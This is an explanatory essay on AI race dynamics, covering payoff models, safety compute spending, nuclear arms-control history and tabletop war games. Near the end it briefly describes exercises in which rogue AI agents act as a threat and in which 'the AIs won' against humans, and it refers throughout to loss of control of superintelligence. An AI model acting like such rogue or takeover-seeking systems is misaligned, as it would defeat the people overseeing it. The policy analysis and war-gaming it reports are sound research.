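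Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is less likely, at least for now. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another's seemingly harmless research, and they think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if the leader's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Holding a lead may therefore be safest while AI is still fairly weak, and most dangerous when the leader would most want to pause.

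The trap is also weaker if a lead brings only an ordinary advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would let any country dominate the rest. A state at level 30 on an imaginary scale of AI capability might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Without one, a rival has less reason to attack and the leader has less reason to hurry.

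Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these doubts change the payoffs of racing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race. A side that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. They then reduce the payoff from racing together to 1, because of the added danger, and the payoff from racing alone to 3, because dominance is uncertain. A side whose rival paces now gets 3 whether it races or not, so racing is no longer better in every case.

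They ask readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, but here that order depends on an exact tie. Someone who thinks dominance is slightly more likely would still see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks it is slightly less likely would see a stag hunt. Their stronger argument is that racing makes the rival more likely to race, because the rival feels threatened or concludes that mutual restraint is impossible.

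Chip controls could lengthen the lead without making the leader more careful, because they could also raise enmity between the rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if controls made the lead 50% longer and enmity 50% higher, the leader would be no more careful than before. The case for controls therefore depends on how much enmity they add as well as how many months they add to the lead.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

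A long lead can give a leader that fears losing control of AI a reason to wait. Katzke and Futerman use an example to explain why states might race despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a fatal loss of control. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as a fatal loss of control, so it builds. But if China were so far behind that this chance fell to 5%, the United States would do better to wait.

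A longer lead makes the leader more careful only if the leader takes the danger seriously. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by doing extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government cares about the result. The Trump administration has said it aims for global AI dominance but, in their view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. It also hasn't consistently tried to lengthen the lead. It allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, though it announced tighter restrictions in November 2026.

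Even if every American developer were two years ahead of China, they could still be only weeks apart. In Anthropic's first scenario, several American laboratories share the lead. None of them could safely give up six months of the country's lead unless the others did the same, so Amodei's argument depends on a law that binds them all. A longer lead would remove one objection to such a law, that China would overtake the United States, but Congress would still have to pass it.

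Anthropic's scenario does not describe a slowdown either. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, whereas slowing down to work on safety would tend to shrink it. America uses the lead to set rules and norms, win markets, strengthen its cyber defences and gain leverage over Beijing. Each of these uses gives it a reason to keep the lead instead of giving some of it up for safety.

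The missile race of the 1960s is a discouraging precedent, because the United States built most of its long-range missiles after it knew it was ahead. But a developer can slow down without a comfortable lead. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, even though it had close rivals. A leader's willingness to slow down therefore depends only partly on the length of its lead, and a policy that only lengthens the lead may change little.

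A leader willing to pause might need to do so more than once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dangers such as misuse or loss of control can appear at several stages, including long after the first AGI. If the rival kept advancing at the same rate, a two-year lead would allow four six-month pauses, while a four-month lead would be too short for one. Some precautions also take longer than any likely lead. However quickly the technical work goes, legislatures need time to debate and pass laws, and institutions need time to adapt.

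## Does spending more on safety calm a race or speed it up?

The safety cost, which researchers also call the safety tax, is the time, money or performance that a project gives up to be safer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that delays a release for more testing and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. If safety required no such sacrifice, even bitter rivals could not get ahead by neglecting it.

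Making safety easier to achieve should therefore calm a race, and Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. But the effect depends on whether safety work costs a project money or delays it, and a project may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it.

### Losing money and losing time

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model the two kinds of cost separately. Two projects race through W rounds of development. In each round they share a benefit b from the products they have built so far, and whichever finishes first wins a prize B. A safe project pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe project pays nothing and moves at a speed s above 1, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. (Here s is speed, not a safety level.)

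The projects do not work out their best strategy. They belong to a population of 100 and copy each other. A project that earns f₁ copies one that earns f₂ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. A project can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe, which means that it starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move.

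In a short race the prize dwarfs the earnings from each round. Two safe projects share it and earn an average of B/2W per round. Two unsafe projects finish sooner and earn sB/2W, unless they suffer a setback. Both are therefore better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But safety may not spread even then, because an unsafe project takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against one safe and one unsafe rival, a safe project earns a total of B/2W, and an unsafe one earns (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/2W). Safety spreads only if the first amount is larger, which requires

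p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe projects are 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe behavior spreads and the projects gain from it, so a rule that forced them to be safe would only slow progress. Above 78%, safe behavior spreads without a rule. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. Regulation helps there because every project would be better off if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. With five projects in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, since a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe project that wins the prize.

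Neither formula includes the cost c. Projects in a short race neglect safety to save time, so a grant that paid for safety staff would change nothing unless it also made safe work faster. Even faster safe work might not be enough. If unsafe projects were only 2% faster, the dilemma zone would run from 2% to 67%, which is wider than before, because even a tiny speed advantage still wins the whole prize. Making safe work almost as fast as unsafe work removes the temptation to cut corners only if a small speed advantage seldom decides the race.

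Money matters more in a long race, where the prize is so distant that projects care mainly about what they earn in each round. With b = 4, c = 1 and no inspections, two safe projects earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2, before any setback. Both projects do better by being safe once p exceeds 2c/b, or 50%. But conditional safety spreads once p exceeds c/b, or 25%, because a conditionally safe project does well against others like it and an unsafe rival can exploit it only once. Between 25% and 50%, the projects are more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging them to take risks. Halving c would halve both thresholds, to 12.5% and 25%.

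Han and colleagues base this recommendation only on the developers' earnings, which a setback can at worst reduce to zero. They also try a version in which one project's setback ruins its safe rival, but the thresholds for short races stay the same because the safe rival has already lost the prize. If an AI disaster could also kill bystanders, a government would have reason to demand safety at a much lower p.

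Stafford and Trager object that the model leaves out strategic choice and assumes that a kind of natural selection can eliminate unsafe developers. This selection requires many races and survivors who can learn from them. The model therefore fits competition over ordinary AI products better than a single race to superintelligence.

### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of this game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player ahead at the end won 100 units. The winner could then lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

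Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their rival had just done so, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The rules may explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. That round carries a 7% risk if the maximum is 60% and a 10% risk if it is 90%, so playing one unsafe round was tempting in both cases.

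The findings about rivals and falling behind come from exploratory analysis, not planned comparisons. The players also endangered only themselves. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven language models, which followed very different strategies. Some could recite the rules but not keep track of the race, so simulations with such models are a poor substitute for experiments with people.

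### When some projects have more influence

In Han and colleagues' model, any project can compete with and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the projects in networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. The results barely change on a regular grid. But if a few projects, the hubs, have many neighbours and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone of a short race. The hubs tend to choose safety, and other projects copy them.

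A regulator could use this by concentrating on the hubs, the best-connected projects. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the hubs always safe, many other projects in the dilemma zone became safe too. Where the danger was low, most of the others kept their speed, so the intervention did little to slow progress. In a long race the intervention could go too far, because one permanently safe hub among a thousand projects was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

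The hubs are influential because they compete in more races and so earn more. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each project's earnings by its number of neighbours, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. The result seems most relevant to the wider AI industry, where many small companies copy a few large ones. The leading companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

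### Who should get a subsidy?

Governments can also change the price of what developers buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model projects that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If a project spends X on performance and Y on safety, it achieves

performance P = BX^β and safety S = AY^α/P^θ.

A and B measure how productive the project is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. θ determines how much harder safety becomes as the AI becomes more capable. S is the odds that the project causes no disaster, so S = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A project's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

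If computing becomes cheaper and every project doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 0.5, odds of 9 rise to 10.7, and the chance of avoiding a disaster goes from 90% to 91.5%. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 7.6 and the chance to 88.3%. For identical projects, cheaper computing makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it, in which case a tax on computing would do more for safety than a subsidy.

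The answer therefore depends on θ, which is hard to measure. It could be low or even negative for products such as self-driving cars, which customers will not buy unless they are safe. It is probably higher for an AI that is dangerous because it is so capable. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, but that may not hold for systems that can act on their own.

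A large enough subsidy to a single project makes the race very safe, because the rivals can no longer compete and the recipient can therefore concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous by pushing the rivals to cut corners on safety.

When one project is more cautious than its rival because it fears a disaster more, helping the less cautious rival is often better. The rival reacts strongly to competition, so an advantage lets it spend much more on safety, while the cautious project gives up little safety even when it is behind. The case for helping the cautious project is stronger if its rival believes that safety is trivially easy and if only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by computing many examples but did not prove them.

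All of these subsidies pay for computing that the recipient can use as it likes. A government could instead pay only for safety research, but a company might then cut its own safety budget by the same amount. A government could also fund a public project that puts safety before speed, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find can help in some circumstances.

A company might also move computing power from serving customers to safety research, without cutting its capability research. It would lose business but not fall behind in capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that this could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the technology is less dangerous. Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by at most one more percentage point. But Gan studies a single company under a regulator, and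 in a real race the company's customers could move to a rival.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks as technology becomes safer. Competition can strengthen it, because a project that does not use a safety improvement to go faster may lose to one that does.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose two equal companies can each be careful or fast. If both are careful, there is no danger and each has an even chance of a prize worth 1. A fast company beats a careful one, but its AI may cause a disaster that costs each company 4. If both are fast, one of them wins and its AI carries the same risk. A new safety method halves that risk from 12% to 6%:

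| A company's expected payoff | 12% risk | 6% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fast against a careful rival | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Both fast | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Careful against a fast rival | −0.48 | −0.24 |

When racing carries a 12% risk, the game is a stag hunt, so companies that trust each other will both be careful. When the new method cuts that risk to 6%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both companies race. If they were careful before, the method raises the risk from zero to 6% and cuts each company's payoff by more than half. If they were already racing, it halves the risk.

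*Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example of a similar reversal, in which enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology carries a 21% risk of disaster, neither state uses it, and the overall risk is about 4%. If research lowers the 21% to 16%, both states use the powerful version at once, and the overall risk rises to about 17%. Even if research lowered it to 6%, the overall risk would still be higher than the original 4%.

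Reversals this large are probably uncommon. The states in that example must choose between a few distinct versions, so a small improvement can make them switch from one to another. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, built by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies can adjust their risk gradually. Competition can still cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough in this model, but total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions that, according to the post, are very unlikely to hold in practice.

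Both models imply that safety research does the most good when developers are already reckless, because a company at full speed can't respond to extra safety by speeding up. More careful companies can, so they are the most likely to cancel out a modest safety improvement, although a large enough one still helps. An enforced speed limit would prevent this.

Safety research can also speed up a race directly if its results make AI more capable. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model by adding a regulator that taxes developers for speeding up the race and spends the money on safety research. In this model, the tax eventually ends the rush to deploy, but only if the research it pays for does not also improve capability.

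### What safety costs in practice

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that it would hand the lead to China. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) estimates how much of the lead is at stake. The main bills that year required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their AI could help cause mass casualties. Alexander supposes that the tests might cost a company $25 million, or about 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies suggested that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. Later requirements, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. If America can train models ten times as large as China's, a 2% cost would reduce that ratio to about 9.8.

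Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, a 2% advantage equals only three to six days. Chip smuggling matters far more. In one projection, it cuts the American advantage in computing added during 2026 from 31-fold to tenfold. Some safety rules might protect the lead. For example, California's SB 53 requires companies to report how they guard unreleased models against theft.

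The calculation's weak point is that it converts delay into money. A law requiring a month of testing before each release could delay it by a month, however cheap the tests were, and only the lost time matters in Han and colleagues' short race. The estimate also covers only modest laws. Alexander allows that it could be too low by a factor of ten, and that several such costs together might change the outcome of a close race.

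Some safety measures already take up more than that. In August, OpenAI put the compute overhead of its safety monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the same overhead applied to all of a country's AI computing, it would reduce a tenfold advantage to 8.3 times. By Alexander's conversion, that would take one to two months off a lead that may be only four months long. A rival that adopted the same monitoring would have the same overhead, so a common standard would shorten the lead much less than a rule for one country.

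### How much developers spend

The most specific figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The estimate excludes computing that serves customers, and it covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to change if developers agreed to pace themselves.

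Figures for staff are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside spending on capability. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counts publications instead, using a language model to sort each company's research by title. Counting publications probably overstates the share of effort that goes into safety, because companies have more reason to keep their capability research secret.

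There are no comparable figures for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese developers, and no data series long enough to show whether safety's share falls when competition increases. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing and publish how they divide it. In their hypothetical example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing without pacing and 20% with it.

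Even complete accounts of spending would not show how much a company must give up to be safe. A company might spend 6% on safety because that is enough, or because competition keeps it from spending the 30% it needs. To tell which is true, outsiders would have to know how much risk remains after the spending, and how much sooner the company could release its next model without that spending.

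## What do past arms races and war games show?

Nobody can measure enmity, the risk of disaster or the size of the prize well enough to test the models on a real AI race. The closest substitutes are past races between governments and games in which people act out a race. AI policymakers borrow most from the nuclear race. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

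### A race against a rival that had stopped

The original Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler warned that Germany might use it to build a bomb. Britain was the first country to start a concerted bomb programme, but it later paused the work and sent its experts to join the Americans as junior partners (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

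Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The United States kept racing for about two years after Germany had effectively dropped out. The Allies learned how little the Germans had achieved only in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

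The news prompted one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, to leave the Los Alamos laboratory, because the threat of a German bomb had been his only reason for being there. Nearly everyone else kept working. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan was still going on, and some officials expected the bomb to give the United States more leverage over the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The government had also spent nearly $2 billion, which it would have to justify to Congress.

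In a stag hunt, a project has no reason to race once it learns that its rival has stopped. The Manhattan Project suggests that real programmes are harder to stop, because the people running them find new reasons to continue. It is weaker evidence that a developer would continue if its own project put it in danger. Stopping would not have made Americans any safer from their own bomb, so the project's leaders had little reason not to finish it.

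### An ally that built its own bomb

In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and a year later they agreed to keep collaborating after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress didn't know about them when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The act barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain.

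In January 1947, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs.

The McMahon Act was only one reason for the British programme. Zaidi and Dafoe date the programme's restart to the use of the bomb in August 1945, a year before the act, and the government had approved a reactor to make plutonium by the end of 1945. Ministers wanted influence in Washington and doubted that the United States would defend Britain in every crisis. The act confirmed their doubts and removed the main alternative, relying on a shared programme.

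The case suggests two problems with merging AI projects to prevent a race. First, two leaders made the promise, and a legislature that had never heard of it could cancel it. Second, Britain's scientists took home much of what they had learned, so excluding their country delayed its bomb without preventing it. A partner expelled from a joint AI project would also leave with its researchers' knowledge, and perhaps with copies of the software.

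### The plan to put the bomb under international control

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, influential people in its government seriously considered giving up that monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe stress how unusual this was. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, worked out a plan with consultants who were led by David Lilienthal and included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The plan appeared in March as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

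The report argued mainly that a ban backed only by inspection would fail. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* reproduces the key sentence, which says there is "no prospect for security" in a system that relies on "police-like methods". The same uranium mines and plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended to do with them. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's fissile material, as a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex explains. Any mine or plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

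President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. The report had deliberately avoided enforcement and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch added penalties for violations and insisted that no member of the United Nations Security Council should be able to veto them. He presented the revised plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different proposal.

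| Dispute | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | An international authority owns or manages the dangerous materials and inspects every country | A ban comes first; from late 1946, inspection bodies within the Security Council system |
| **Sequence** | Controls begin to work, and the United States then gives up its bombs | The United States destroys its bombs, and controls follow |
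| **Veto** | No veto over penalties | The great powers keep their veto |

The dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first was probably the hardest to settle, because either order required one side to take a risk before the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

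Gromyko defended the veto by arguing that great-power unanimity was the basis of the Security Council's work, in remarks quoted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Baruch worried that a violator could use the veto to block its own punishment. Acheson thought the dispute was irrelevant, since nobody could punish a great power against its will without going to war.

The Soviet position on inspection changed. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes the change using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country seemed to oppose verification altogether, which made its case look weak. Molotov then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. But the bodies would belong to the Security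 Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of December, 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, it had no chance of being adopted by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*.

Better drafting probably would not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway sees no sign in the cables that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had given up whatever hope of agreement it had by mid-1946. That July, when the talks had barely begun, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough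 causes.

It is harder to say whether the United States and the Soviet Union were in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. That fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever the other does. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his, which fits a stag hunt, in which a hunter leaves if he expects the others to leave. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that historians know much less about the Soviet side, and that one large shock might have changed how a single episode turned out.

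### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists, politicians and military leaders wanted the United States to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. A committee of the government's leading scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met that October and unanimously opposed the effort.

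Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join it in promising not to build one. They argued that this promise would need no inspectors. A country would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and other countries would very probably detect the test from a distance, as American aircraft had just detected the first Soviet atomic test. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

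The proposal addressed the weakness that had troubled the 1946 talks. A country could keep the promise without admitting inspectors, and it would lose little if another country broke it. Jervis gave most weight to the second condition in explaining when states can safely cooperate. Truman never put the proposal to Moscow. On 31 January 1950, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and within minutes he decided to go ahead with an American one.

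Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do, but not what it would do if the United States held back on the hydrogen bomb. The British officer who assessed the railway to Seistan in 1903 had not asked that kind of question either. Asking it might not have changed the outcome for Truman, though. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the 1940s, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

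The United States exploded a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller and less advanced thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and one of the modern type in 1955. The American physicist Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could safely have waited, because its atomic bombs were already very powerful and it would have had time to catch up after a Soviet test. If York was right, the United States could have found out at little risk whether Stalin would hold back, even if he probably would not have. Waiting would have resembled Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which a company with a small lead tests its rival by slowing down first.

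### Two treaties of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the spring of 1972. The Soviet Union secretly violated the weapons convention on an enormous scale, but both countries largely kept to the missile treaty for three decades.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine industry. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the Soviet programme.

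In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist from Biopreparat, an agency within the programme, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

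Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, said he had believed the United States was also cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention until he toured American sites in 1991. If his superiors believed the same, the convention failed as cooperation can fail in a stag hunt, because each side's secrecy let the other assume the worst. But they may simply have seen an easy advantage that nobody could detect. The United States did not restart its own programme in response. It could tolerate Soviet cheating because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

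The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Each country could protect two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. Both sides relied on satellites to verify compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's.

It worked partly because cheating was slow and hard to hide. A nationwide defence needed huge radars, which took years to build and were easy to see from space. American satellites spotted one at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The Soviet Union at first insisted the radar was for tracking satellites, but admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the lag before a rival noticed cheating was short compared with the time needed to gain from it.

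The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was easy to keep while both sides thought that racing to build missile defences would gain them little. A defence cost more than the extra missiles needed to overwhelm it, so neither side expected to win such a race. The United States shut down its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. A later administration wanted missile defences more, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

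A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding warheads. In 1972 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* offered the failure of 1946 as a lesson for the next round of talks. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, presents the agreements of the 1970s as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. The two countries did cooperate, but they started with a weapon that neither badly wanted and shifted their competition to what the agreements left out. A limit on the size of AI training runs could similarly shift competition toward finding more efficient methods.

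### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ran the nuclear programmes, while private companies develop most AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expect those companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore need laws in both countries to bind the companies.

AI is also in daily commercial use. In 1946 nuclear power was still a prospect, so the Atomic Development Authority could have taken over the world's reactors without closing any working business. An international body that owned all advanced AI would take over products that more than a billion people use, along with some of the world's most valuable companies.

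AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test a copy. Someone who steals an AI model can use it at once if they have enough chips. Controlling chips is the closest equivalent to controlling uranium, though chips have many more ordinary uses.

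The technology's own behaviour is another danger. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that this was virtually impossible, and the project went ahead. No comparable calculation can show that a superintelligence would be safe. Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents with AI are probably harder to prevent than accidents with nuclear weapons, because AI systems are complex and adaptive. They also think the danger is harder to recognize. Delegates debating the Baruch Plan had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but negotiators over AI may have to act before anything as vivid has occurred.

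This difference could make cooperation on AI easier as well as harder. Each superpower could regard its own nuclear programme as a gain because its bombs did not threaten its own people simply by existing. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a selfish reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin lacked. Cooperation on AI may therefore be more likely than the nuclear record suggests, if leaders come to believe in the danger.

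Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. The ABM Treaty protected the balance between countries that could do this by limiting missile defences, since an effective defence would have upset it. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which extra AI capability stops being useful, so a country that was content with parity in missiles may not be content with parity in AI.

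Some differences from 1946 may make an agreement easier to reach. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and knew far more about each other.

### Acting out an AI race

Games can include features that the nuclear cases lack. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, people play the leaders of governments and AI companies. It usually has four teams, with roles such as the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that much shorter versions had not worked.

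By 2024 its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. Teams usually raced by default, including the companies, whose interests often clashed with those of their own governments. Teams often caught up by hacking rivals and stealing their models, which made a lead worth less to teams that neglected security. Players reached international agreements, but often began to cooperate late in the game, when AI was already very capable, and some agreements did not hold. The games that ended well generally involved cooperation between teams that had started as competitors.

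These patterns match several of the models' predictions, but they are only weak evidence for them. The facilitators reported what they had noticed and remembered rather than recording decisions systematically, and some of them had also designed the game. The rules give players competing aims and a technology worth racing for, so the races partly reflect the game's design. Players also know that the game will end by evening, so they can't build trust over years and won't have to live with the result. Findings that the rules don't dictate, such as how late players turned to cooperation, are more useful.

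RAND, an American research organization, has run a larger programme of shorter exercises. Girven, who works on it, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which comes to about 13 players per two-hour session. The programme aims to prepare officials for a crisis rather than predict one.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six sessions to describe Two Moonshots, the RAND scenario closest to an AI race. Players act as senior American officials and first hear that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support.

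Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected AGI to bring a lasting first-mover advantage also tended to favour a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed the government's usual procedures.

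In the payoff tables, the choice between racing and pacing depends on how large the prize and the danger seem, and players in this exercise disagreed about both despite having the same briefing. Many of them wanted better ways for the government to check technical claims about AI, since everything else depended on whether the Chinese plan and the company's announcement were credible. Nobody played China, so the exercise can show what might push American officials towards a race, but not whether an offer to cooperate would have succeeded.

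Other RAND scenarios deal with AI threats besides races. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four sessions of Robot Insurgency, in which the threat comes from rogue AI agents instead of a rival country. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten sessions, with 119 participants, about the use of AI to make biological weapons.

Which governments take the danger of AI seriously may matter as much as how many do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise, and one player has described two sessions with opposite outcomes. In the first, an American government that was competent and very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent and worried government was China's, the other players behaved as the group expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed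 this to China having much less leverage. Two games aren't proof, but the idea is worth testing because the rivals are interchangeable in most models.

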